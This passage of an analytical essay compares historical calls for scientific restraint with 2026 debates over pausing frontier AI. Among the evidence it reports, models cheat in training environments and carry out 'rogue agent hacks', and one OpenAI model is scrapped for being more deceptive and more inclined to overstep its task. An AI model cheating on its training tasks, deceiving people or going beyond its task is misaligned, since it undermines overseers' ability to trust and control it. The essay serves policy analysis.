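That is about 4 percent overall. Even if everyone who had signed by 2 August worked at one of these three companies, the share would be only 5 percent. These figures understate support among researchers, because the totals include people in sales, law and other departments, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff. Some people who did not sign may also have agreed with the statement, or not seen it in time. But claiming that a majority supported it would require guessing what the non-signers think.

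There is better evidence that fear of catastrophe is common among the leaders, especially at Anthropic. Coxon said so as he left, and Hubinger, Marks and Benton then confirmed it. All three were responding to his resignation, so their statements were not independent. All four had also worked at Anthropic, which has attracted people worried about AI since its founders left OpenAI to start it. Their testimony is much weaker evidence about Google or Meta.

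According to paddo, Mowshowitz called the response to Coxon a preference cascade, in which people who have been hiding an opinion start to express it once they see others doing so. Lichtenberg suggests a less flattering possibility, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein named an availability cascade. In this kind of cascade, a claim comes to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it.

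Both probably happened, but to different people. By Benton's account, Hubinger had worked on these risks for almost a decade, so he was unlikely to be picking up a new belief from a viral post. The public's case is different. Leike had said something very similar two years earlier to a much smaller audience, and opposition to data centres had grown a great deal in between. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore weak evidence that his warning was sounder than earlier ones.

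People who agreed about the danger still disagreed about what to do. In this episode, the demand for a temporary ban came from someone who was leaving, while the executives who stayed supported pacing. Most leaders of these companies may well support having the option to slow down, but support for slowing down immediately looked much rarer that summer.

### Did the companies agree to something that cost them nothing?

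When the statement came out, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The companies had endorsed a request for someone else to build some tools, which committed the companies to nothing. One of them had helped write the request. A month later, on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than its best public model.

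The companies defended themselves by citing the competitive pressure that the signers had described. As in the two-team game, a company can sincerely want joint restraint and still refuse to go first. Endorsing a request that required little of them therefore doesn't show that the companies were insincere, but it is also poor evidence of sincerity, because a company that never intended to slow down could have endorsed it too.

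In his comment on the statement, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Amodei made one unilateral commitment in his September essay, to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Under his plan, companies and governments would act together later to limit the speed of progress.

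Individual employees also risked little by signing. An Anthropic researcher who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. This makes for a less impressive contrast with 2024, when OpenAI's current employees signed the "Right to Warn" letter anonymously. Those employees were criticising their own company's conduct, while the 2026 signers blamed competitive pressure rather than any particular company.

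Hubinger and Marks took a greater risk by saying publicly, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, that nobody had a reliable way of aligning the systems the company was trying to build. Anthropic does not seem to have punished either of them. But they did not call on it to stop, and the OpenAI staff who favoured a slowdown were talking about the whole industry. There is still little evidence of how a company would treat a current employee who publicly demanded that it halt its own next model.

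### The charge of marketing and regulatory capture

Critics have long suspected that these warnings serve the companies. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress investors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, calls the warnings regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and thinks that talk of slowing frontier AI development protects the company from competitors.

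Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse and allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But he doubts that Anthropic should help decide how fast everyone may go, because it was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was about to sell shares. A limit that slowed all companies equally would tend to preserve their existing order, so a leader could gain from it even while sincerely fearing the technology.

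Coxon anticipated the charge of marketing, writing that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Ramkumar made the same point on PBS after bringing up Sacks's charge. Benton added that Hubinger had been working on the problem since long before there was money in language models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had kept warning about risks and supporting regulation even when people accused it of hype.

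These replies work well for Coxon and fairly well for Hubinger, whose belief predates the business. They work less well for Amodei, because he still runs the company and his critics are complaining about his history of supporting regulation. His proposed remedy, outside evaluators with real access, helps him somewhat. Such evaluators could report that a company's warnings were exaggerated or that its safeguards were worse than it claimed, so a company that issued warnings as marketing would have reason not to want them. This argument depends on the evaluators being independent, which is why Trent's title mentions owning the referee.

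Amodei's change of mind is harder to interpret. He thinks pausing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about aligning dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable, but it also means restraint became worthwhile at about the time Anthropic took the lead. The hacking incidents happened at about that time too, so the timing proves very little.

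### Should worried employees leave?

On 8 October 2026 the newsletter Transformer published an open letter from Yoshua Bengio to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio (2026) told those who truly put safety first that it was time to leave the frontier AI companies. He admitted that he had spent years playing down the same risks, believing what he needed to in order to keep doing work he loved. Hellman had said much the same about his fight with the NSA.

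Bengio thought safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that each company must arrive first because only it can be trusted, and he did not expect adequate regulation in time. He also quoted Coxon's account of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and decided to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as they could.

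Bengio conceded that people inside AI companies have far more information and resources than the public. He suggested other places they could work, including LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His appeal was therefore also an effort to recruit, though LawZero has no shareholders who would profit from it.

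In November, Amodei made the case for working at an AI company (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He argued that the danger depends on how carefully people train, inspect and hold back their models. Since several companies and countries can build powerful AI, he thought it mattered a great deal who built it and how. To influence rivals, he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He said those companies usually become more interested in the practice as a result.

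Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic encourages other companies to copy its safety practices. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic also encourages them to race and the practices are badly inadequate for superintelligence. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

The effect of a resignation depends on the employee's job. When a pretraining researcher such as Coxon leaves, the company has one fewer person making its models more capable, but when a safety researcher leaves, it may build at the same speed with less care. Bengio's appeal is therefore riskier than it sounds if only safety staff act on it, unless so many leave that the company cannot release models without them. The argument that someone worse will take the job is also weaker when hundreds leave together than when one person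 does.

Employees who stay can also confirm a critic's account with more authority than they could from outside, an advantage Bengio does not discuss. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon made news because he still worked at Anthropic. But employees can use that authority only by speaking in public, and most of the people Coxon described had not done so.

Benton's move to METR may offer a way to keep some of the information without working for the company. Anthropic has promised evaluators such as METR access like an employee's. If the access is as good as promised, and other companies grant it too, safety researchers can leave for an evaluator and still see what the companies are building.

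## What separates the calls that were adopted from those that were not?

Insiders have sometimes persuaded whole fields to hold back and sometimes persuaded nobody. The table compares ten of their calls and two requests from the NSA, which was an outsider to the people it asked. In the table, an outside threat means a rival or enemy that people feared at the time. The table omits the AI employees' statement of July 2026 because its signers were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

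| | Proposer's standing | What would stop | Who had to agree | What compliers lost | Lever | Outside threat | When it would end | Peer reaction | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fission, 1939** | Low, with eminent allies | Publication | Laboratories in four countries | Time, perhaps funding | None | War approaching | When publishing was safe | Mixed | A few weeks, in some laboratories |
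| **Fission, 1940** | Fairly high | Publication | American journals and authors | Time | Journals | War in Europe | No date | Some doubts, then consent | Nearly complete in the US |
| **Hydrogen bomb, 1949** | Very high | One weapon | The President | A possible military lead | None | Soviet atomic bomb | Advisers disagreed | Split | Three months |
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** | Very high | Two types of experiment | A few laboratories | Seven months | Plasmids, then grants | None | After risk assessment | Mostly warm | Seven months |
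| **Cryptography papers, 1981 (NSA)** | Outsider | Publication without review | Each author | Very little | None | Foreign governments | No date | Mixed | Partial, for about a decade |
| **Star Wars money, 1985** | High | Accepting SDI funds | Each researcher | Grants | None | Soviet missiles | No date | Mostly warm in physics | Thousands pledged, research continued |
| **Bird flu, 2012** | High | Some H5N1 experiments | Mostly the signers | One year | Their own control | None | When safety rules were ready | Mostly warm | One year |
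| **Risky virus research, 2014** | High, mostly in other fields | Making potential pandemic viruses | Virologists or their funders | Grants and projects | Federal funding | None | After risk assessment | Bitterly split | Three-year US funding pause |
| **Heritable editing, 2019** | Very high | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Governments worldwide | Very little | National laws | None | After perhaps five years | Split over a formal rule | No global moratorium, many national bans |
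| **AI pause letter, 2023** | High | Training beyond GPT-4 | All leading AI companies | Market position | None | Commercial rivals | After six months | Split | None known |
| **Mirror life, 2024** | High | Creating mirror bacteria | Very few laboratories | Little so far | Research funding | None | If evidence showed it was safe | Mostly warm | No known attempts, US funding ban |
| **AI code-breaking, 2026 (NSA)** | Outsider | Some cryptography research | Three companies | Part of their lead | Government pressure | China | No public date | Some frustration | Probably paused |

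Many of these entries are judgements, and another reader of the same history might change several of them. But high standing clearly doesn't guarantee success. Eminent people backed the successful call for a halt in 1974, but also the advice of 1949, the moratorium proposal of 2019 and the AI letter of 2023, none of which was adopted.

### Fission in 1939 and 1940

The two attempts to keep fission research secret are useful to compare because they involved the same plan, the same physics and mostly the same people, but only the later one worked. Protection for authors' credit can't explain the difference, since both plans would have recorded the date of each paper. A change of mind about the bomb can't explain much of it either, since Fermi cooperated in 1940 while taking little interest in a bomb.

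That leaves the war, Breit's official position and the smaller number of groups that had to agree. All three changed within about a year, but some details help to separate their effects. In the spring of 1939, with no war and no committee, Szilard's friends had already won over the Carnegie group in Washington and leading physicists in Britain, and Columbia was holding back its papers. Weart writes that the plan "lacked chiefly the acquiescence of the French". A year later, Pegram got Fermi to withhold the carbon measurement before Breit had a committee. It was evidently possible to persuade one laboratory at a time without a war or an official request, at least for a few weeks, but Szilard could not persuade all of them at once.

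A plan can become much less likely to hold as the number of groups that must comply grows. Suppose each group has an 80 percent chance of complying and decides independently. A plan that needs five groups then holds 33 percent of the time, and one that needs twelve holds 7 percent of the time. For all twelve to have an 80 percent chance of complying, each must be about 98 percent likely to comply.

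Research groups watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. But a journal editor who holds back everyone's papers replaces many decisions with one, which may have been Breit's most important advantage over Szilard.

### Recombinant DNA and pandemic viruses

Virologists in 2014 had invested far more in the disputed work than biologists had in recombinant DNA in 1974. As one would expect, the virologists resisted calls for restraint much more strongly.

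*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) offers a different explanation. It argues that the recombinant DNA guidelines show scientists can regulate themselves when they are engaged in the process, although recent disputes over pathogens seem to show otherwise. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, argues almost the reverse, that experts failed because they treated a political question as a technical problem they could settle among themselves.

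The 2012 bird flu pause is a better comparison than those used in either of these arguments. Fouchier and Kawaoka had about as much invested in their work in 2012 as in 2014. In 2012, they stopped their experiments for a year under a pause they had proposed and could end. In 2014, when the proposal came mostly from other fields, they joined the group opposing it. Their investment evidently didn't make them refuse every pause, though it probably made them keener to keep control of their work. The 2012 pause was also narrower and was initially planned to last only 60 days, so control may not be the whole explanation.

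Investment may matter more for how long restraint lasts. Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for a federal bioethics commission, *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, found no known violations of the voluntary recombinant DNA halt and two confirmed violations of the NIH guidelines that followed. In one of the two, in early 1977, researchers in San Francisco cloned rat genes, including the one for insulin, in a plasmid that an NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. The breach apparently began as a misunderstanding, and when the researchers learned of it, they destroyed the insulin clone and repeated the work with a certified plasmid.

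The other violation was deliberate. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at UCLA, put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He also broke the rules protecting human subjects, the more serious offence. He resigned as department chair and lost several grants.

Only two violations are known from two decades, but Cook-Deegan thinks there would have been more if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible, because the scientific rewards were growing while the danger looked increasingly speculative. He compares the early halt to asking racing drivers to "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag", which is much easier than permanently limiting their engines.

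### Eminent advisers without the power to decide

The physicists of 1949 were at least as eminent as the biologists of 1974, but only the biologists could carry out their own advice. The physicists had to ask a president to give up a weapon, and their eminence did little more than get them a hearing.

CNAS (2022), a defence think tank in Washington, summarises the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's eight factors that influence whether a weapons ban succeeds. One is whether the weapon has proved militarily or strategically useful, because countries tend to resist banning weapons that have. The hydrogen bomb had not yet proved useful in 1949, but Truman's advisers expected it to.

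Governments can also impose restraint that researchers dislike. Cook-Deegan writes that for most of the period from 1974 to 1997, the United States would not fund in vitro fertilisation research or riskier research on fetuses, mainly because of the politics of abortion. Many researchers thought the policy unwise, but he found that those with federal money had nearly always obeyed it. Private clinics didn't need the money and carried on. In 1988 an office of Congress concluded that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field by refusing to fund it.

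Export law had a similar gap. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States used export law until 1996 to hold back private companies' development and use of cryptography, by classing the techniques as munitions. But academic cryptographers had been publishing since the 1970s. This kind of pressure can make people comply without convincing them, but only if they depend on whoever applies it.

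An outside threat seems to help some requests for restraint and hurt others. War made American physicists more willing to keep secrets in 1940, while the Soviet atomic bomb made Truman less willing to give up a weapon in 1949. Secrecy keeps information from a rival, but giving up a weapon may let the rival get ahead. Both concerns applied to the NSA's request in 2026. It asked companies to stop research, which could let China catch up, but officials also feared that China would steal the results.

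### Reaction and uptake have different causes

Peer reaction seems to depend mostly on how many careers a call threatens and whether the people making it would have to stop their own work. Colleagues were fairly warm towards the recombinant DNA letter and the mirror-life warning, which threatened few careers and came partly from people who would have to stop. They were much colder towards the 2014 statement on viruses, which threatened more careers and came mostly from people whose own work would be unaffected.

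The number of kinds of experiment a request covers is less useful for explaining whether it was adopted. The 1974 letter and the 2014 statement both covered a limited class of experiments, and even a narrow request can rule out most of one researcher's work.

Calls for restraint seem more likely to be adopted when they require few separate decisions and when someone with power over the research wants restraint. Fission secrecy in 1940 and the biologists' pauses of 1974 and 2012 all worked, and each required few decisions. Mirror life looks similar, but nobody has yet come close enough to building it to be strongly tempted to continue.

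The 2014 virus statement and the Star Wars pledge show that researchers' reactions to a call can be a poor guide to whether it is adopted. Most virologists were never persuaded by the statement, but the government stopped funding the experiments anyway. Majorities in many physics departments signed the Star Wars pledge, but other researchers took the money.

Peers with political influence can still affect whether a call is adopted. According to The New Atlantis, after the First World War the American Chemical Society lobbied successfully against the Geneva Protocol, a treaty banning the use of chemical weapons.

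Saying when restraint will end may make it easier to accept, but this was neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption. The 2023 AI letter asked for a six-month pause, and nobody stopped. Physicists in 1940 complied without an end date, although Breit had told them he expected to publish their papers eventually, which happened in 1946. According to APS News, John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, warned the American Physical Society's president that publishing papers on once-classified matters might bring "possible criticism in certain quarters".

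### Cases that fit badly

The response to the proposed moratorium on heritable genome editing is hard to explain. The number of governments that had to agree helps explain why it was never adopted worldwide, but not why leaders of the field argued over a measure that would have required them to give up so little.

Critics of sending messages to extraterrestrials seem to have had little success, even though their field was tiny and a delay would have cost very little money. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes how, from about 2005, some people in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence became enthusiastic about sending signals into space. Others feared attracting hostile attention and asked for a conference first. In 2006 one of these critics, the science fiction writer David Brin, wrote that most of the community had ignored them.

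In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted principles that would have let an international body decide whether to send messages to extraterrestrials, but they never took effect. In 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages, but someone sent another as recently as 2017.

No one had the means to make the senders stop, which could explain why they continued but not why they were so dismissive. Perhaps they felt they would lose a lot by delaying, because sending messages was the whole project. If so, grants and careers are too crude a measure of what people give up.

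AI Impacts also considers two cases in which physicists thought they could calculate the danger. During the Manhattan Project, they calculated that an atomic bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. In 1999, a committee judged that a new particle collider on Long Island was very unlikely to destroy the Earth. Both projects went ahead. Biologists in 1974, the people worried about messages to space and the signers of the 2023 AI letter had no agreed calculation, and all of them asked for a pause, but only the biologists got one. Whether anyone can check the danger is therefore a factor, but it seems to affect whether people ask for a halt more than whether they get it.

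### Maas's list of delayed and abandoned technologies

Matthijs Maas searched much more widely, for any technology that people had delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt. In comments on an online forum, he said his list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more investigation. He also rated how strong the restraint was in each case, and called those ratings subjective.

Maas's Verfassungsblog essay sorts delayed or abandoned technologies by apparent cause. Some came late because nobody noticed the opportunity, or because inventors misunderstood the law. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Governments abandoned other technologies because of cost, risk, treaties or political infighting. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Maas concludes that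 restraint has been more common than one would expect if states and companies simply pursued their interests.

One objection is that many of these technologies were expensive or worked badly. Maas writes that electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine. But their batteries also limited their range, which may partly explain why people saw electric cars as less adventurous.

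The objection is strongest for long delays. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that the writer Brian Potter used Claude to check a wide range of inventions and found that most could not have come earlier. The aeroplane, for example, had to wait for an engine powerful enough for its weight. A long gap before an invention therefore usually indicates a missing component rather than restraint.

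Potter's result is weaker evidence about projects that governments designed and then cancelled, because these may look less workable in hindsight than they were. Settling this requires knowing what the people who cancelled them believed at the time, but Maas acknowledges that their reasons are often hard to establish. He thinks real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion was behind only a few of the cases.

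Maas was also asking a broader question than whether insiders can persuade their colleagues. Hardly any of the examples in his essay began with researchers asking their own field to stop. They are better evidence that societies sometimes give up a promising technology than that a warning from inside the field will make them give it up.

### AI Impacts and resisted temptations

AI Impacts used a stricter definition, which excludes technologies that nobody wanted. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then chose promising ones to study, and Jeffrey Heninger investigated three. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people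 gave up.

| | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| **Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate)** | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| **Nuclear power, in some countries** | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
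| **Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines** | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards risked blame for harm but not for delay |

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concludes that social norms can restrain valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them. He thinks scientists have unusual influence early in a technology's development. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, published a paper on cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere, a subject most of his colleagues had avoided. Within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. Crutzen's standing may have helped to end this restraint. Ending a restraint is presumably easier than starting one, because anyone who wants to resume the research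 can do so without waiting for the others.

Korzekwa warns that he wrote with somewhat more confidence than he felt. His main doubt is whether any single company or government was tempted. For example, a vaccine that arrives two months early could save many lives without earning its maker much more money. He can't say whether the temptation was worth closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, so these cases may not show people resisting a large temptation.

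A more serious problem for explaining restraint is that the project selected cases where it happened. Norms were strong in all three, but they may have been equally strong in cases where people went ahead. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* offers a partial comparison. It notes that most technologies face no ban, that successful bans take a concerted effort, and that most of the historical evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years.

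### Why famous cases mislead

Ignored warnings leave few records, especially when they came from obscure people, and this can distort how much a person's standing appears to matter. Suppose eminent and unknown people each make 50 calls for restraint, and fields adopt 15 of the calls from eminent people and 5 of those from unknown people. Eminence then triples the chance of success. But if historians forget 40 of the 45 failures by unknown people and remember every other call, the surviving record shows that eminent people succeeded in 15 of 50 cases (30 percent) and unknown people in 5 of 10 (50 percent), so eminence appears to reduce the chance of success.

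The failure of 1949 therefore does not show that standing is useless. The overall success rate of these calls is also uncertain, because quiet successes can go unrecorded as easily as ignored warnings.

Writers also often use dramatic cases to support particular proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept prohibitions, but a single success is weak evidence of how often this happens. People also disagree about what the famous cases teach. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that researchers looking at mostly the same events disagree about the role of secrecy in managing a powerful technology.

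The possible causes also tend to occur together. As a field matures, it gains laboratories, money and products, so more groups must agree to stop and they would lose more by stopping. Both obstacles were greater for virology in 2014 than for recombinant DNA research in 1974, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Even if each of the table's seven possible causes had only two values, there would be 128 combinations, and twelve cases can cover fewer than a tenth of them.

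### What a better study would count

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, offer a good model from arms control. They asked whether states find it harder to limit weapons that resemble civilian technology and have many uses. They wrote rules for what counted as a case and applied them to existing lists to get 24 weapons technologies. They also checked the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010 for any limited weapons they had missed. They left out technologies that are neither weapons nor weapon platforms, such as semiconductors and internal combustion engines, because arms control is about managing weapons. Including them would also have exaggerated the support for their theory, since states had little reason to limit them.

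A study of research restraint could start by collecting every request for restraint from a fixed set of sources, such as the letters pages of *Science* and *Nature* and the minutes of scientific societies. These sources must include requests that were ignored as well as those that were followed. Two people could independently code each proposer's standing, the number of groups involved, the burden of complying and the means available to secure compliance, using only documents from before the outcome. They should also record how the danger could be checked and what the people asked to stop cared about most.

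To measure uptake, the researchers could count the relevant experiments before and after each request and compare the change with that in similar work that nobody had asked to stop. This would help to distinguish restraint from a loss of interest that was already under way. To study the reaction, they could collect published replies and track the proposers' later grants, jobs and collaborations.

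Such a study would need far more than twelve cases. Suppose a lever raises the chance of adoption from 20 to 50 percent. Researchers would need about 80 calls, half with a lever and half without, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need more calls to separate several factors that tend to occur together. Even then, the study would miss most private requests, such as Robert Pollack's telephone call to Paul Berg in 1971, which we probably would not know about if Berg had ignored it.

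## What does the record predict for AI researchers who argue for pauses or limits?

Twelve cases give some idea of what to expect when AI researchers ask for restraint, but they are too few to yield probabilities. The five predictions below are inferences from them. The list was written in December 2026, when the year's events were already known, so matching those events is weak evidence for the predictions. Later events will be a fairer test, and the last column lists what would count against each prediction.

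| Prediction | Basis in earlier cases | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments and companies will adopt narrow limits before a general pause** | Biologists halted particular experiments, never their whole field | A government or several leading companies stop all frontier training while narrower limits are still only proposals |
| **As long as they fear rivals, more AI company staff will support preparing for a slowdown than starting one** | The Paris physicists of 1939 praised a pact and then published | As many staff as signed the July 2026 statement ask their own companies to stop by a certain date |
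| **Without an outside lever, restraint will not hold across several AI companies for long** | Fission secrecy held once journals withheld everyone's papers | Three leading companies hold back the same work for six months with no government or supplier pressing them |
| **Accidents will change more than warnings do** | Laboratory accidents preceded the 2014 virus funding pause | A serious accident changes nothing, or companies stop because of an argument alone |
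| **A voluntary promise to stop will weaken as keeping it gets more expensive** | Review of cryptography papers fell apart as the field's commercial uses grew | A company stays stopped for six months while a rival overtakes it |

### Narrow limits and general ones

The prediction about narrow limits has the weakest historical support. Insiders have rarely asked for a general halt, and Truman rejected a request that covered only one weapon.

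Still, Congress has so far behaved much as predicted. The news site Semafor reported that Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill on catastrophic biological or nuclear risks, and that consensus behind it was growing.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency had working rules (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). People who evaded the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' definition of superintelligence includes AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Some existing models arguably do that, so the ban might cover products already on sale. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought Congress might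 have only a remote chance of passing an AI safety law before the November election. None of these bills seems to have become law since.

International promises have been modest. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

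### Preparing for a slowdown

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that they expected Anthropic to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An agreement would have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. One company could stop immediately, but they thought this would mostly change which company led.

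Seven weeks later, "Pacing the Frontier" also asked for the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to start slowing down. Bengio describes a similar gap at the United Nations, where he, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on the summer's incidents around the beginning of October. He says their speeches were very similar to his, but he thought the chief executives were not acting as if they believed they had a choice. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

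The best evidence against this prediction is the November survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to stopping, and staff at frontier companies have more to lose than most other researchers.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

AI companies held back some work in 2026. Much of it was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks in simulated environments and earns rewards for success. Most of the details below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026).

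| | What stopped | Reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, April** | Changes to its training environments | Models were finding ways to cheat faster than staff could fix them | Changes resumed after about a month |
| **OpenAI, summer** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | The Hugging Face hack, and signs that its Astra model might be a dangerous hacker | Training resumed after two weeks |
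| **OpenAI, August** | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It wanted more evidence that the model would behave | The run was still on hold on 18 August |
| **Anthropic, August** | Riskier training environments for unreleased models | Its own models' hacks during tests | Most of the training had resumed by the end of the month |
| **OpenAI, September** | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was more deceptive and more inclined to overstep its task | OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions |

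The summer pauses mostly support the prediction about accidents. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry credited the employees' statement instead. That explanation is doubtful in OpenAI's case, because Altman said within about two days of the statement's release that the Hugging Face hack had forced a pause.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, two House members responded with a bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous AI systems. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, 2026).

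Anthropic's April freeze fits this pattern less well because it came before any of these hacks. Anthropic's staff had seen models cheating in training, and during the freeze they found problems in more than a tenth of the environments. The biologists of 1974 and the scientists who warned about mirror life also acted without an accident. People who can see the evidence may not need an accident to persuade them, so accidents may matter most for convincing everyone else.

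All of these measures were partial or short. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) summed up the two companies' efforts with "neither is stopping". OpenAI began a new training run on 28 August, ten days after saying its largest run was on hold, and it is unclear whether they were the same run. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards. This was its first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

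OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from restraint, and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. When it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But by mid-November Epoch AI, a research group, was comparing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's best public model in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Scrapping the model therefore delayed OpenAI by weeks.

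### The missing lever

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have decided on their summer pauses separately, and neither could easily have checked what the other was doing. In mid-August, according to Axios, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August it disclosed its own pause, which had lasted several weeks and so had probably begun by mid-August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who runs a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

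The only halt that probably covered three companies at once was in code-breaking research, and it followed a government request. This supports the prediction that getting several companies to stop takes outside pressure, though the halt was only weeks old.

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra but shouldn't have been the one to decide, since its competitors have strong incentives to rush. Companies have asked governments to take on this role but have resisted some of their attempts to do so. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, as Axios reported. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require.

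### Anthropic's promise to halt

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, listed capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped this self-imposed conditional moratorium in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, but laboratory trials were inconclusive and took so long that stronger models were released before the trials ended. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers. According to Semafor, an executive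 told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it had a significant lead in building a highly capable model, it would delay until it lost that lead. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own safeguards were worse than theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

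Anthropic's policy defines highly capable models partly by whether AI is dramatically speeding up AI research, for example by doubling the rate of progress. In November 2026 Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's best public model was roughly level with Anthropic's that month, so Anthropic probably didn't have a large enough lead to trigger a delay.

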